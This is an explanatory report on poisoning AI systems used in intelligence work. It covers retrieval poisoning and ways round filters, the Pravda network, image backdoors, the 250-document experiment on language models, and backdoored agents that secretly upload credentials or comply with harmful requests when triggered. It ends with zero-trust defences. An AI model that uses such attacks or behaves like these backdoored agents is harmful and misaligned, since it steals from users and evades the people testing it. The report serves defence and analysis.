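If an attacker picked pages at random, 0.13 percent of planted comments would get through, and most of the failures would be on pages without comments. On pages that have comments, about 4 percent would get through. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as one experiment suggests, an attacker picking at random would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting software.

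Some people already feed bad data to web crawlers on purpose. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to trap crawlers in endless generated pages or supply them with faulty text and code. They found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a published training dataset. One document will do no harm, but the results for code are more worrying. About two-thirds of the samples from one tool contained invented facts or broken logic, yet 93.6 percent passed a public filtering process, compared with 95 percent of genuine code. The filters checked whether a document looked well formed, not whether its content was correct.

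### How a few passages take over an answer

An adversary who poisons training data may wait years for a result. Retrieval poisoning works as soon as the false document enters the store. The software that runs the store converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, and typically scores each passage by the angle between the two lists:

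score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Some systems add a score for matching keywords. The program then gives the model the top few passages, often five, and the model writes its answer from them.

A planted passage therefore has to rank above only the few genuine passages closest to one question, however large the store is. The tests in *Divide and Doubt* (2026) add a few false passages for each question to stores of 2.7 and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. Genuine passages often mention a subject in passing, while an attacker can write one that addresses the question directly. If the model receives five passages, five planted ones can displace all the genuine ones.

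*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time in tests of an attack called PoisonedRAG. Later attacks needed only one. The single document in *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false answer as news. It states that the old answer used to be right, invents an event that changed it and attributes the change to supposed authorities. It could influence the answer even without ranking first. This kind of lie is difficult for an intelligence service to handle because military facts do change. A brigade that was in one town last week may be in another today, and a good model should prefer the newer report.

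These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-run store. The *ToxicRAG* tests used 100 questions per dataset and four fairly small models. Researchers also count success generously. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. An attacker also has to get the passage into the store and guess the question, though guessing may be easy because any adversary knows analysts will ask where its missile launchers are.

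### Filters that learned the wrong clue

Most published defences screen retrieved passages before the model reads them. Many report near-perfect detection, but Kumar and Sahaym found a reason to doubt those results. PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage, and at least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used such passages. A filter can score well in these evaluations by detecting the repeated question, which a real attacker could leave out. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, 93 percent of the passages still reached the top results, and a filter called RAGuard missed most of them. In other tests, they padded short false passages to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words.

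| Filter | Change to the planted passages | Missed before | Missed after | Genuine passages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Question deleted | 19% | 76% | 10% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Padded to normal length | 0% | 83% | 24% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own | Padded to normal length | 0% | 99% | 2–3% |

The false-positive rates in the last column come from separate tests on four document collections. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report this rate, though a filter that blocks a quarter of genuine reports would be hard to use. In the bottom row, after the padding, the filter still gave planted passages higher suspicion scores than genuine ones about 95 percent of the time. But nearly all the scores had dropped below the cut-off for blocking, so it let almost everything through. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard themselves, so the original might do somewhat better.

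Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, had more success in a narrower setting. Their system compares new network traffic with a store of labelled past traffic. The simulated attacker relabelled records of real attacks as harmless. Such records still resemble other attacks, so the defence lowers the ranking of records whose content does not fit their label. Accuracy recovered fully with 1 percent of the store poisoned, and to 57 percent of the original level with 30 percent poisoned. However, the original level was low, with the undefended system scoring 0.27 out of 1 on the same test cases, against 0.68 for a standard classifier.

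This defence depends on a contradiction inside the record, and a well-written false article about a brigade contains none. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the more general point that a defence that reads only the text relies on material the attacker chose. Information about who supplied a document, and when, is harder for an outsider to fake. Apurba and colleagues also tested documents containing hidden instructions to the model. These changed the system's verdict in 35 to 55 percent of cases when it read one document, and in at most 2.4 percent when it read several. Using several documents therefore helps, provided the same attacker did not write them all.

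### Forged pictures of real attacks

In March 2026, during the Iran war, the Tehran Times posted two satellite pictures on X that appeared to show a US base in Qatar before and after its destruction (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). Fact-checkers at AAP traced the "before" picture to Google Maps and found that it showed a US naval base in Bahrain (*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*). The "after" picture carried SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's image generators add to their output. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture from February 2025, with every vehicle in exactly the same place.

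The attacks were real. Al Jazeera had reported that two missiles hit Al Udeid, the main US base in Qatar, and Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* notes that genuine satellite images later showed damage to a US radar site in the north of the country. According to DW, verified images also showed damage at the base shown in the forged picture. An analyst who believed the forgery would have got the place and extent of the damage wrong, while one who spotted it and dismissed the whole story as propaganda would have missed a successful strike.

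Another fake image seemed to show that US or Israeli jets had bombed a decoy, the outline of an aircraft painted on an Iranian airfield. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and Islam concluded in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* that someone had made it with Google's tools. Anyone who believed it was genuine would have been misled about how well painted decoys work.

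The New York Times identified more than 110 fake videos and images in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. As the title indicates, genuine satellite pictures also became harder for the public to get, so independent checkers had less to compare. The count includes only detected fakes, many of them clumsy. SynthID also can't identify pictures from generators that don't use it. Content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin, could help where cameras and publishers support them. More simply, an intelligence service can take its own picture of the site or order one directly from a satellite company.

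None of these cases involved a forged document, which can be harder to check than a faked image. A faked image of an airfield has to match the terrain, the shadows and earlier images, while a forged order needs only the right names, dates and layout, which a language model can imitate from genuine examples. Once somebody adds the forgery to a document store, it can also corrupt the answers of a language model that retrieves documents from that store.

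### The Pravda network

The main documented campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish content from Telegram channels and Russian state media in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports 150 domains. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. The counts cover different periods and may define a site differently, but all of them show a very large network.

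The Pravda network has few readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to manipulate AI systems, as Meduza reported in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it doesn't prove that the people who run Pravda share the aim. The low readership may also just mean that a cheap automated site has failed to attract readers.

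Two audits of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots seem to conflict, but both can be right. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false stories 33 percent of the time. ISD found that popular models rarely cite Pravda sites. NewsGuard tested stories that the network was known to spread, often ones that few other outlets cover. A chatbot can also repeat one of these stories without citing Pravda if it found the story elsewhere.

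This supports a rival explanation, that Pravda mainly turns up where little else has been written. If only Russian outlets have written about an alleged laboratory in a Ukrainian town, a search for it returns Russian outlets, whether or not anyone planned to deceive a model. The two explanations are compatible, since a campaign against models would work best on subjects with few other sources. The rival explanation is probably more useful to a defender, because it suggests that a model should warn its user when all the passages it found come from one group of sites. It also suggests that intelligence work is unusually exposed, because analysts often ask about obscure places and units.

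Evidence that Pravda has changed what models learn in training is weaker. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though a single monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages. The researchers also gave a large Meta model the opening of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. This test could not show whether models memorise Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

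DFRLab also ran tests that found no effect. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, yet the model could not reproduce them. Many pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge were archived without their text, because they load it with a script that the crawler does not run. DFRLab's conclusion that Pravda will "almost certainly" skew future models therefore goes further than its results.

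Developers can exclude known sites from training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with the Pravda network, and can also block them from retrieval. Neither measure catches copies of the material on other sites. ISD found hundreds of other web pages that cite the network, and Hershkovitz notes that its material has entered several language editions of Wikipedia.

### When the analyst and the model have read the same lie

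An analyst might read on a local news site that a port has closed to civilian ships, then get the same answer from a language model. The two sources seem to agree, but the model may have retrieved the same article, a copy of it, or a Wikipedia paragraph that cites it. In that case she still has one source, and a hundred copies would add almost nothing. Hershkovitz describes this as a distortion that people and machines share, since both now learn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets.

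If she then reports that the model confirmed the closure, the next person who asks may get an answer that cites her report as an official source.

When a model answers from retrieved documents, the analyst can ask for the passages it used and trace each one back to whoever first claimed to have seen the closed port. If they all lead to the same anonymous Telegram channel, she has only one report, from an unknown source. An answer that comes only from a model's training can't be traced this way, so it shouldn't count as confirmation. A fresh radar image of the port or a call to a shipping agent there would be real evidence, because neither depends on the article.

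## Poisoned training data and what the model learns from it

A poisoned training example is harder to correct than a false document in a data store, which an analyst can delete. Training uses every example to adjust the same parameters, the internal numbers that determine the model's output, and deleting an example afterwards does not reverse its effect on them.

### How a wrong label changes a model

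Take an invented classifier that sorts overhead pictures of vehicles into lorries and missile launchers. It computes a probability for each class. The training program then computes a loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the label that came with the picture:

loss = −log p(label)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the average loss over a batch of pictures, makes those changes and goes on to the next batch.

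The training program can't check a label against the world, so it treats false labels like true ones. A false label can even have more influence than a true one, because the strength of each adjustment in a standard classifier is proportional to 1 − p(label), where p(label) is the probability the model currently gives that label. If the model gives a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a launcher, the label "launcher" pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.1, while the label "lorry" pushes it down with a strength of 0.9.

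Now suppose that a fraction ε of the pictures of one kind of launcher have the label "lorry". If p is the probability that the model gives to "launcher", the two pushes balance when

(1 − ε)(1 − p) = ε·p, which gives p = 1 − ε

If a tenth of the labels on pictures of launchers are wrong, the model gives "launcher" a probability of about 0.9 and still classifies the pictures correctly. The classification changes only when more than half of those labels are wrong. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, because training on one picture also affects how the model classifies similar ones, but the proportion of wrong labels still explains much about poisoning.

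An attacker using label flipping can get past the halfway mark by concentrating the false labels. Suppose a classifier uses only a vehicle's length and would otherwise put the boundary between lorries and launchers at 10 metres. If a labeller marks most launchers between 10 and 11 metres long as lorries, the boundary moves to about 11 metres. If these short launchers make up 4 percent of the test pictures, accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points, and a tester would probably notice. But if the same labeller also prepared the test pictures, the errors count as correct answers and accuracy hardly changes.

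False data scattered at random does more general damage, which depends on its share of the total. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted known shares of the training text of several language models. They measured perplexity, a score that rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. On clean text, the relative rise was roughly

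Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would normally be 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size. But in every case the damage grew with the share, so an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse needs a lot of bad data.

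### A trigger that the test pictures lack

A backdoor needs much less poisoned data. The attacker puts a trigger, such as an orange roof square, on a few launchers in the training pictures and labels them as lorries. Only a tiny fraction of all launchers then have false labels, but every launcher with an orange square does. For that group ε is 1, so the model learns to classify launchers as lorries when the square is present. The clean pictures do little to correct this, because none of them contain the square.

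Researchers usually report two figures for a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. For the invented classifier, suppose that 50 of 10,000 training pictures were poisoned, or 0.5 percent. The results might look like this:

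| Test | Model trained on clean pictures | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures classified correctly | 1,900 of 2,000 (95.0%) | 1,896 of 2,000 (94.8%) |
| Launchers with an orange square classified as lorries | 8 of 200 (4%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

A tester who doesn't know about the orange square sees only the top row. A few pictures with the square might turn up in the ordinary test by chance, but they would make little difference. If a fraction q of the test pictures contain the trigger, A is the clean accuracy and S the attack success rate, then

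measured accuracy = (1 − q)·A + q·(1 − S)

With two such pictures in a test of 2,000, measured accuracy falls from 94.8 to 94.7 percent. The sampling error of a test this size is about half a percentage point, so the fall would be too small to notice.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, give a similar military example, also invented, in which a small magenta square makes a classifier label military jets as airliners. They cite earlier attacks that succeeded nearly 98 percent of the time after altering 0.1 percent of a dataset. They think an engineer checking a large dataset by hand would probably miss the altered images, though they know of no study that has tested this.

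### Experiments on overhead pictures

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews early work in which researchers planted backdoors in models that process satellite and aerial images. Brewer and colleagues added a white square, 25 pixels wide, to satellite images from two datasets, one of land uses, such as golf courses, and one of road quality, and labelled those images falsely. The trained model classified ordinary images normally but gave the attackers' chosen answer when the square was present.

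Dräger and colleagues blended fragments of another image into the whole picture, which is a less obvious trigger than a white square in the corner. Their model mapped aerial pictures by labelling each pixel as road, building or another class. Its maps were accurate for clean pictures but false for those with the trigger. Xu and colleagues noted that such blending could still change a picture's visual style, so a careful person might notice it.

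The review shows that these attacks are possible, but it doesn't report how much of the training data was poisoned or how often the attacks succeeded. The radar experiments it covers altered images given to models that had already been trained, which is evasion rather than poisoning. The review therefore provides no evidence on radar poisoning, although radar models learn from labelled examples in the same way and should in principle be vulnerable to the same attack.

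Studies of ordinary photographs and video give more exact figures. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger against YOLOv3, the detector that Du and colleagues attacked with printed patterns. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned examples and levelled off once that share passed 0.9 percent, while normal detection remained stable. The type of trigger can also matter a great deal. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a wave pattern across the picture was extremely effective with 2 percent of the examples poisoned, while a random square was only moderately successful even at impractically high shares.

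An overhead trigger would also have to work from different heights and in different light. It may work better than the printed patterns that failed in the Mojave Desert, because an attacker who controls training pictures can include the trigger at many sizes. A field trial with a drone would settle this. The review listed physical backdoors in overhead imagery as an open question.

### When every label is correct

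Checking the labels by hand would expose the launchers marked as lorries. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, so this check finds nothing.

One way to do it is to alter a picture slightly so that a person still sees a lorry, but the model's internal numbers for it closely match those for a particular picture of a launcher. Training on the altered picture then makes the model more likely to label the launcher picture "lorry". *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared several attacks and found that they were highly specific to the target picture. An attacker who wanted to hide his own red car, for example, would have trouble if a camera later photographed it in slightly different surroundings. As the dataset and the number of poisoned pictures grew together, the success rate of one attack rose from 46 to 72 percent, while that of another fell from 100 to 82 percent.

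Another method exploits resizing. People usually label a picture at full size, but a program shrinks it before training. An attacker can arrange the pixels so that the shrunken version shows something different. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) tested this on a dataset of 4,921 face photographs. Thirty poisoned pictures, 0.61 percent of the total, gave the attack a success rate of 95.4 percent. Satellite pictures are large and often cropped or shrunk before training, so reviewers should check the version the model receives as well as the original.

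An adversary could poison a model with unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If nearly all the lorries in them stand beside orange tarpaulins, the model may learn that a tarpaulin indicates a lorry. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe the mathematics of such false associations. Suppose that 500 of a dataset's 1,000 pictures show launchers, and that 500 of the 1,000 were taken in snow.

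| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers, before | 250 | 250 |
| Launchers, after | 350 | 150 |
| Lorries, before | 250 | 250 |
| Lorries, after | 150 | 350 |

The dataset still has 500 launchers and 500 snowy pictures, so simple counts show no change, but the correlation between launchers and snow has risen from 0 to 0.4. Mohus and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on image generators, using pictures of faces and food. The generated pictures reproduced the false association without looking any worse. A detector trained on such pictures can pick up the association too.

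### The 250-document experiment

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They ran each combination three times with different random starting points.

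Each poisoned document contained the opening of a genuine document, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it as soon as the main training ended. They compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

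Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. It worked on the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

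If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a bigger training set is no safer and may be easier to attack, because its pages come from more places. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which would make a bigger training set safer. At the average length of these poisoned documents, 0.1 percent would mean about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. A filter that removes 99 percent of 155,000 documents still leaves about 1,550, so even a good filter may not be enough.

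The balance between true and false labels suggests why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to reverse what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. They also found the pattern in fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on selected examples. When they taught a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

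Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into a particular training set, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training one model on clean text, its backdoor gradually weakened.

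### More harmful behaviours, and other numbers

Experiments in 2026 dealt with some of these doubts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, language models that can run commands on a computer, poisoning only the main training text and keeping all later training clean. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned agents secretly uploaded the user's credentials once the computer's date reached a chosen year. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used a mild behaviour, replying in German to someone called Michael.

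| Study | Stage and model size | Number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Main training, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Hu and colleagues | Main training, 4 billion | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | None worked below 750; success became common from about 1,000 |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | Fine-tuning, 8 billion, with 100,000 clean examples | 500 worked, 400 did not |

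The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the training method, and it can be much lower than 250. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 15 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison rests on few runs, but it is further evidence that model size offers no protection.

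Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. Their strongest trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the success rate was 13 percent in the smallest model, 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. This is a generous measure, but an attacker who gets many chances may need only one success. The poisoned models scored 58.5 percent on general tests and the clean ones 58.3 percent, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

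But the attack succeeded far less often with less poison. With a rarer trigger, the largest model ran the command on 20 percent of prompts when 0.1 percent of the text, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and the 2,500-document result supports this caution.

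Clean data can also help the attacker by keeping a backdoor hidden. Across 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never showed the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. With fewer clean examples than poisoned ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest tended to misbehave on ordinary requests, where someone might notice. Chance had a large effect near the threshold for learning the backdoor, where four runs with the same data had success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent.

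*Homeopathic Learning* reports that 5,000 poisoned examples on their own produced the behaviour 0 percent of the time, while 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced it 92 percent of the time in one run. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once each training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 percent even among 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean data is therefore not a reliable defence when the poisoned examples can't be found.

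### Ways into an intelligence service's training data

Even an intelligence service that never trains on public text takes in data from other people. Labelling contractors are an obvious route for poisoned data, especially at an agency that buys as much labelling as NGA. If a contractor labels a million pictures and one employee handles 1 percent of them, that employee could mislabel up to 10,000 pictures, far more than the 50 poisoned pictures needed for the hypothetical classifier.

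The employee doesn't need to alter any picture either. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the researchers falsified only the labels. A higher share of false labels made the attack stronger and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. To attack the vehicle classifier this way, the employee would find pictures of launchers that already stand next to something distinctive, such as a water tower, and label them as lorries. Souly and colleagues also mention that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they say researchers know less about how feasible this is than about planting text on the web.

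An insider on the engineering team could do more. He could alter both the training and test data, or leave the data alone and change the code that computes the loss. Esfandiari and colleagues note that their test for poisoned data would not detect such a change. Ordinary drift monitoring would also tend to miss a backdoor, because the model's performance on normal pictures stays the same. Conti judges that a compromised engineer offers the best chance of success but the greatest risk. This seems right, and an adversary with a willing labeller may prefer to use the labeller because it is safer.

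Allies share data because good examples are scarce. A country may have hundreds of pictures of a rare launcher that its partners have never photographed. If someone has poisoned that collection, every model the partners train on it may acquire the same backdoor, and the models will then give matching results because they share the flaw. The partners may also hesitate to question data from a friendly service or be unable to inspect how it was collected.

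Partners who don't want to share their pictures can use federated learning, in which each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the adjustments to a central server. The server combines the adjustments, usually giving more weight to partners with more data. This protects secrets, but nobody else can look at the pictures behind a suspicious adjustment. One compromised partner could send poisoned adjustments along with useful ones.

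Developers can also inherit poison from a model that someone else has trained. They often start with such a model and adapt it with their own examples, because overhead images are slow and expensive to label. Esfandiari and colleagues cite research in which further training could not remove the poison. A valid signature would show who published the model, but a publisher can sign a poisoned one. Good test scores are also weak evidence that a model is safe. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agents had average scores within a percentage point of the original model's on 18 standard tests.

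### Retraining on the model's own detections

A detector in use produces thousands of labelled pictures a day, which are attractive for retraining because they are recent and cost almost nothing. But if the detector labels a launcher as a lorry and nobody corrects the error before retraining, the next version learns from the false label.

Suppose that each false label in the archive leads the next model to make r new errors of the same kind, and that analysts correct a fraction c of them. Then

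new false labels = r·(1 − c)·previous false labels

This example uses invented values, with 50 false labels at the start and an r of 1.5. If analysts correct 20 percent of the errors, each round produces 1.2 times as many as the last, and the fifth round adds about 124. If they correct half, each round produces a quarter fewer than the last, and the fifth adds about 12. A service would have to measure r for its own detector, which it could do by planting a few known errors in a test copy of the archive, retraining, and counting the new mistakes.

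The correction rate may be lower than it looks. An analyst who sees a high-confidence label on a blurred picture may accept it, particularly at the end of a long shift, and the software then records a human confirmation. Such agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct, because the analyst saw the model's answer first. Having a second person label a sample of pictures without seeing the model's answers gives a better estimate of c.

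An adversary can also reinforce this loop without access to a computer, though it would take time and luck. Once a model has learned to overlook launchers with orange squares, the adversary can paint squares on more launchers. Each launcher the model misses may enter the archive as another lorry, which would strengthen the backdoor without further help from the labeller who planted it.

### Has anyone poisoned a fielded military model?

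None of this research documents an adversary poisoning a military model in service. The researchers poisoned models and datasets they controlled, and Conti cites no successful example. Esfandiari and colleagues do cite a real-world attack, in which someone added hateful text to a civilian dataset of film reviews.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. A government that discovered a poisoned model would have good reason to keep it secret, to avoid embarrassment and to hide how it found out. If a backdoor went undiscovered, the government would have nothing to report, because the model would keep passing its tests.

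Successful cases are probably rare. Most of the experiments assumed that the attacker could get samples into the training data, which is the hardest step when the data belongs to a foreign military. A real attacker also has to predict which pictures or documents the engineers will keep, and can seldom test the finished model. A labeller or engineer with legitimate access avoids many of these problems, so poisoning by an insider is more plausible than by an outsider, at least for models trained mainly on classified data.

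To prove that someone had poisoned a particular military model, investigators would need to find the suspect examples, retrain the model without them and show that the behaviour disappeared. Pallakonda and colleagues made this comparison for their own agents, and the version trained without the poisoned examples never uploaded the credentials. Investigators would still need evidence about who had handled the data to show that an adversary had planted the examples.

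## What a zero-trust data architecture checks

In a zero-trust architecture, software checks every request to read or change data and logs the result. The checks can keep many unauthorized people away from a model's training data, and the logs can help investigators find out who handled it.

### A decision on every request

Many older networks concentrate their defences at the edge, so anyone who gets past the firewall and logs in, including an intruder, can reach most of the machines inside. *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Data Pillar* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a 2017 theft from a large credit reporting agency. The intruders entered through one vulnerable server, obtained more login details and used them to reach 51 databases over 76 days. They took the records of 148 million people. The NSA thinks zero trust could have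 prevented the theft or at least reduced it.

The standard description of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 from NIST, the US standards institute. It defines zero trust as a way to make "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. Least privilege means that people and programs get only the rights they need for the task.

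Suppose a labeller wants to open a picture archive. Her request goes to a policy enforcement point, which sits between her computer and the archive. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy administrator, which gets a decision from the policy engine and then opens the connection or refuses it. The administrator can close the connection later if the engine revokes its approval.

The signals that the policy engine weighs include, according to Rose and colleagues, the user's identity and rights, the software on her computer and whether it is intact, the time, her location, her past behaviour and reports of current attacks. The right password may therefore not be enough if it comes from an unpatched computer at three in the morning.

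Rose and colleagues compare an enforcement point to airport security, where everyone who passes the checkpoint is trusted and can walk around the boarding area. An enforcement point can't apply rules beyond its position, so designers should put it as close as possible to whatever it protects. Old databases often can't work with an enforcement point of their own, so their owners may have to put one gateway in front of a whole group, which may not protect each database individually.

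### When the protected thing is a single record

NIST's model grants access for a session, and one session could cover an entire archive. A data architecture can instead grant access to each record separately. The Pentagon's zero-trust strategy has seven pillars, one of which covers data.

Under NSA's guidance for this pillar, data owners catalogue their data and then tag it with details such as its classification. Software compares a record's tags with the attributes of the person and device requesting it. It can also use the tags to decide what to encrypt. People tag data by hand at the basic level, while at the advanced level software tags it and looks for mistakes.

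Tags that tell people how to handle a record need as much protection as training labels, because an attacker who changes a tag from "suspect" to "cleared" could do as much harm as one who changes a label from "launcher" to "lorry".

NSA's guidance doesn't ask anyone to sign the tags. A design meant to resist poisoning needs this extra step, which binds each tag or label to one particular record:

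signed label = Sign(k, hash(record) + label + time)

Here k is the labeller's secret key, and the plus signs mean the software joins the items end to end. The signature therefore also fails if someone changes the label or moves it to a different picture.

The right to label should also be separate from the right to add pictures. An archive might divide its rights like this:

| | Read | Add pictures | Add labels | Delete |
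|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No | Its own | No | No |
| Labeller | Those on her list | No | Those on her list | No |
| Training program | Approved pictures | No | No | No |
| Archive manager | All | No | No | Only with a colleague's approval |

Nobody can overwrite an entry in this table. When a labeller corrects a mistake, she adds a new label, and the log keeps the old one along with her name and the time. The NSA similarly wants records of how people access, share and transform data, so that the data's owners can judge whether someone has corrupted it.

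Most of NSA's guidance is about preventing data theft, though NSA also tells organisations to watch for unauthorised changes. Restricting who can change data matters more against poisoning than restricting who can read it. An agency could follow most of the guidance and stop its secrets from leaking, but still let far too many people edit labels.

### One frame, from the camera to the training store

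In this example, a drone's camera photographs a missile launcher at a crossroads. The following steps combine NIST's components with common security hardware and do not describe any particular military system.

Before the flight, a technician enrols the camera. A protected chip inside it generates a secret key that never leaves the chip. The service then issues a certificate that links the matching public key to this camera, so other machines can recognise it.

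The certificate identifies the camera but not the software running on it, so the service also uses software attestation. As the camera starts, the chip records a hash of each program. The ground station sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. An attacker can't replay an answer from before he tampered with the camera, because the old answer would contain the wrong number. A server compares the hashes with a list of approved versions and sends the result to the policy engine.

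The camera then takes the picture, adds the time and position, signs all three and transmits them. At the intake store, the policy engine checks the certificate, the latest attestation and whether this camera belongs on this flight. It lets the camera add the frame, but not read or change anything.

Next, a labeller whose list includes the frame marks the launcher and signs the label with her key. A second labeller does the same without seeing her answer. The training store has its own enforcement point, which might require a valid camera signature, two matching labels from different people and no "suspect" tag. If the frame passes, the training program can read it but not alter it. Engineers who later find a fault in the model can look up who supplied and labelled every picture it learned from.

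A public post can't go through all these steps. Rose and colleagues point out that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on anonymous members of the public. The policy engine can check the program that collected the post or the company that sold it, but not the person who wrote it.

### Gateways between classification levels

The frame may also have to move from a secret network to a top-secret one. Armed forces keep such networks apart and connect them through cross-domain gateways. The Pentagon has a separate instruction on these transfers, which DoW CIO, the office of its chief information officer, lists in its policy library. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department.)

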